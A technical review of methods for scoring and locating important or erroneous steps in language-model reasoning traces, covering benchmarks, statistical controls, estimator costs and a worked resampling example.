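$$F_1 = \frac{2A_eA_c}{A_e + A_c}$$

where *A*ₑ is the share of flawed solutions in which it names the right step, and *A*꜀ is the share of flawless solutions that it accepts. This formula penalizes lopsided results. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) had several language models check grade-school solutions as a whole. One accepted 98.5% of the flawless solutions but located the error in only 45.9% of the flawed ones, which gives an F1 of 62.6, well below the plain average of 72.2.

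To test a numerical score this way, researchers need a threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5 and treats the first step that scores below it as the error. In its comparison, a scorer with additional large-scale step-level training did best, and one trained on pseudo-labels had a very low F1.

ProcessBench leaves strong models little room to improve, since o1-mini already scored 93.2 on the grade-school problems in 2024. Scores from different papers also can't always be compared directly. *VeryTrace* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.899 on the grade-school problems, but that F1 combines precision and recall instead of the two accuracies above. On the full grade-school set, a checker that called every solution flawed would score 0.68 on *VeryTrace*'s measure and zero on ProcessBench's.

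A more serious limitation is that ProcessBench solutions are short, averaging between five and nine steps, while the traces that *Reasoning Jury* collected from one current open model on AIME 2026 averaged 154. *Reasoning Jury* therefore used two other benchmarks with human labels on every step, Hard2Verify and DeltaBench. It scored judges by balanced F1, which combines the share of wrong steps they flag with the share of correct steps they accept.

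| Judge | Hard2Verify | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | About level with the jury |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Three runs of gpt-oss-120b, debating | 82.3 | 61.5 |

DeltaBench is probably a better guide to long traces than Hard2Verify, whose solutions average only 9.3 steps. Scores on DeltaBench are much lower, though this may be partly because it also covers coding and science. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) gives more direct evidence about length. Accuracy at locating the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of runs by tool-using agents.

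Other benchmarks cover different kinds of error. *LSR-Ben* (2026) covers logic and science, and gives the type of each error and the reason the step is wrong. *GPRM* (2026) uses ProcessBench and adds PRMBench, which requires a model to find every wrong step. None of these tests can show whether a model used a step.

Human labels are also uncertain. On the hardest ProcessBench problems, the first three experts agreed on the error's location in only 47.8% of the flawed solutions kept in the benchmark, even though they could consult reference solutions.

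### Controls for any score

If deleting low-scoring steps leaves accuracy unchanged, deleting random steps of the same total length might too, so the test should compare the two. The comparison needs more than one random selection, because a single selection may happen to include a vital step. With 19 random selections, deleting the steps ranked lowest by a useless score would preserve accuracy better than all 19 random deletions only about one time in twenty.

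The same control matters when researchers use a score to help a model. *Reasoning Jury* had a model retry 877 AIME attempts in which the jury had found defects. When the model was told only which steps were defective, accuracy rose from 57.6% to 71.2%. But these attempts included 372 of the 384 that had reached a wrong answer, so retrying without feedback would probably also have raised accuracy. Giving the model the locations of random steps would show how much the jury's choices helped. Adding a description of each defect raised accuracy further, to 76.2%. This gain is better evidence that the jury's feedback helped, because the locations were the same.

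*Position and length.* A large share of the first errors in ProcessBench come in the early steps, so a score that is simply lower for earlier steps could look informative. Bogdan and colleagues explain that position also affects attention scores. A late sentence shares a fixed amount of attention with more preceding sentences, which lowers its score, but it is also closer on average to the sentences that follow it, which raises its score. They found no sign that these effects invalidated their results, but their only correction was to ignore attention between sentences fewer than four or so places apart.

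A simple check is to rank steps by position alone, then by length alone, and see whether the score predicts better than either ranking. Another is to shuffle the scores among steps of similar position and length. If the shuffled scores predict just as well, the original score adds no information beyond position and length.

*Repeat runs.* Scores based on sampling should change little when recomputed. To check this, researchers can split the rollouts into two halves, score every step with each half and correlate the two sets of scores. If the correlation is *r*, the reliability of the full set is about 2*r*/(1 + *r*), so a correlation of 0.5 implies a reliability of 0.67. Model judges should also be compared across runs. The best single run of gpt-oss-120b scored 69.3 on Hard2Verify, 13 points less than three runs combined, mainly because each run missed errors that another found. Step entropy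 is always the same for a saved trace, but that doesn't show that it measures contribution.

A model that answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time will give different answers in two independent attempts 32% of the time, even without an intervention. If its answer changes in 35% of trials after an intervention, that is only 3 percentage points above the natural rate of change. Li and colleagues subtracted this natural rate when they tested interventional step credit.

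However, the subtraction can hide a real effect. Suppose a model is evenly split between two answers, and deleting a step makes it choose A 90% of the time. An answer sampled before the deletion will differ from one sampled after it half the time, but so will two answers sampled before it. The excess is therefore zero, even though the model now chooses A much more often. Comparing the full answer distributions avoids this problem.

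Before treating falling uncertainty as progress, researchers should test this assumption on a small sample of similar questions with known answers, using the same model and token limit. The questions need to be similar because the alignment coefficient can be strongly positive on one task and negative on another, even for the same model. A more direct test is to average the true-answer gains of the steps that lowered answer entropy.

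The sample used to test a score can easily be too small. For a 34-billion-parameter base model on simple word problems, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.27 with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.83, so the true value could be negative, zero or strongly positive. When calculating such an interval for step scores, researchers should resample whole questions, because steps from the same trace are not independent.

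### Hidden use of labels

Methods that compute a score without step-level labels often use such labels elsewhere. Ton and colleagues, for example, used labelled steps to choose their threshold. They also left neutral steps out of the test. Neutral steps had the lowest average gain, so a user would probably find many of them flagged along with real errors.

Sun and colleagues suggest they may not have needed experts to set the cut-off for their ratio of success rates, because any cut-off between 0 and 1 seemed to work better than the usual hard label. But they found this using the same 1,000 human-labelled steps, so it doesn't show that someone without labels could safely choose a cut-off for another model or task.

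The threshold can also come from the benchmark itself. Two of the scorers that Zheng and colleagues tested on ProcessBench give each step a number, and for each they used the threshold that gave the best result on the grade-school problems. The larger scorer's 70.8 on those problems is therefore likely to be an overestimate. It reached 21.0 on the hardest set, where a different threshold might have worked better. Training data can also overlap with a test. PRMBench reuses PRM800K, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excluded every model trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison.

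Outcome labels are even easier to overlook. Li and colleagues tested pruning only on traces with correct answers and took their training labels from correct traces too, so selecting the traces required an answer key. The pruning results also don't show how well the method ranks steps in wrong traces, which users often most want to understand.

Without labels, a user can still rank the steps within one trace by score, but has no good basis for choosing a cutoff below which steps are unimportant.

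### How far different scores agree

Bogdan and colleagues compared three measures on the same 20 traces: resampling, attention from receiver heads, and the effect of blocking attention. The table gives the average rank correlations.

| Measures compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling and receiver-head attention | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Resampling and blocked attention | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
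| Receiver-head attention and blocked attention | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

These correlations are clearly above zero but too low for the measures to be interchangeable. If the scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that only about one in six sentences in the top tenth on one measure were also in the top tenth on the other, compared with one in ten by chance.

Sampling noise is one possible reason for the low agreement. If two measures have reliabilities *R*₁ and *R*₂, the correlation we observe is roughly

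$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

Blocking attention involves no sampling, so its reliability on a given trace is close to 1. If resampling had a reliability of 0.25, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2. For a true correlation of 0.8 to appear as 0.2, the reliability of resampling would have to be about 0.06, which would make its scores almost useless. Noise in the rollouts also can't explain the correlation of 0.19, because neither of the two measures it compares uses rollouts.

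The measures also differ because resampling includes indirect effects and blocking attention does not. This would explain why they agree better on sentences that are close together, where direct effects should make up more of the total. Another possible explanation is that effects between nearby sentences are larger, and so easier to distinguish from noise.

Finally, some of the measures may be partly invalid. A head can attend to a sentence without that sentence affecting the output, and blocking attention puts the model in an unfamiliar state. Some of the agreement between scores may also be spurious, because a sentence's position could affect both. For the comparison with receiver heads, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the absolute values of each sentence's effects on later ones, so positive and negative errors can't cancel, and a sentence with no real effect still gets a positive score.

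When contribution scores disagree, different targets and imperfect measurement together seem a better explanation than noise alone. Researchers could help separate these causes by testing the scores on traces where they know which sentence matters. For example, they could put a random code in one sentence and make the final answer depend on it. Any valid measure of causal effect should rank that sentence near the top, though a score that does so could still fail on ordinary sentences.

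Training results are a much weaker way to choose between scores. When Li and colleagues replaced their unlearning method with simple changes to the text of each step, the trained model was about as accurate and its responses were somewhat longer. Two scores can therefore lead to similar models even if they rank many steps differently.

### Comparing the estimators

The compute requirements below are for a trace of 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Methods that compare successive prefixes need 145 measurements, one for the question alone and one after each sentence.

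| Estimator | What it estimates | Model access | Correct answer needed? | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in step value | Effect on the chance of a correct answer | Continue from a chosen prefix | Yes | 1,160 rollouts at 8 per prefix; 29,000 at 200 | Noise, and dependence on the completer |
| True-answer gain | Help to a predictor of the correct answer | Token probabilities from any suitable model | Yes | 145 short readings, plus any training | Undervalues plans |
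| Fall in answer entropy, by forced answering | Change in the model's certainty | Force an answer after a prefix | No | 14,500 short answers at 100 per prefix | Rewards confidence in wrong answers |
| Step entropy | Unpredictability of the step's words | Saved token probabilities | No | No extra pass | Does not measure any effect on the answer |
| Resampling | Change in final answers when the step is replaced | Continue from a chosen prefix | No | 14,400 rollouts, about 30 million tokens | Misses redundant steps and gradual influence |
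| Deleting one step | Change in the answer without the step's text | Submit an edited trace | No | At least 144 short answers | Other steps may contain the result |
| Shapley values | Average effect across many sets of steps | Submit an edited trace | No | About 250,000 tests for errors within 0.1 | Cost and unnatural text |
| Blocking attention | Direct effect on later sentences | Model internals | No | About 145 passes | Unfamiliar internal state |
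| Receiver-head attention | Attention from later sentences | Model internals | No | No extra pass if the weights are saved and the heads are known | Position effects, and attention without use |
| Interventional step credit | Change in an early answer after unlearning the step | Weights and training | No | 144 short training runs | Assumes the model anticipates the step |

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from small models and mathematics. The correlations above come from a 14-billion-parameter model on ten competition problems, and the tests of interventional step credit used models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The alignment study tested models with up to 34 billion parameters and included school science, and some resampling studies covered legal judgements and workplace scenarios. For a much larger model or a different kind of task, the user's own controls are more informative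 than these published results.

### Choosing a method for one trace without an answer key

Suppose a model compares two bids for a contract and recommends bid B after 144 sentences of reasoning, and the user wants to know why. Step value and true-answer gain can't be used because there is no correct answer to compare with. Human labels could show whether the reasoning was sound, but not what led to the recommendation. Falling answer entropy could show when the model settled on B, but a sentence that states a decision may have done little to cause it. Resampling fits the question best, provided the user can make the same model continue from a chosen point in the trace.

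The user should first run the whole question about 50 times. If the model recommends B every time, no single sentence is likely to show an effect, and changing facts in the bids will be more informative. If it recommends B 60% of the time, the user can take 30 rollouts each from the start and from every tenth sentence, or 450 in all. If the share recommending B is about 60% up to sentence 40 and 95% from sentence 50, the sentences in between deserve a closer look. This coarse search can miss two opposite changes within the same ten sentences, but it takes far fewer rollouts than testing every sentence.

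Next, the user takes 100 rollouts from each of the 11 points between sentences 40 and 50. Suppose the largest rise comes at sentence 46, "Bid A's delivery date is the main risk." The largest of ten differences is likely to be partly luck, so the user should repeat the measurement with 200 fresh rollouts on each side of that sentence. Repeating it for a sentence from a flat part of the trace provides a control. The whole procedure takes 2,400 rollouts, about a sixth of the number needed to score every sentence. It uses roughly 6 to 7 million tokens, depending on where the control sentence falls.

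If the rise holds up, the user should read the rollouts in which the model wrote something else at that point. The remark about delivery may return later in some of them, which would make the sentence look less important than it is. Suppose the model recommends B in 55% of the rollouts where the remark never appears, and in 93% after sentence 46. This suggests that concern about delivery made the model more likely to recommend B, although leaving out the rollouts where the remark returned may have exaggerated the difference. To test whether the delivery date itself matters, the user can give bid A an earlier one and run the whole question again. If the model still recommends B just as often, the date in the bid was probably not the reason for the recommendation, even though writing about it affected the rest of this trace.
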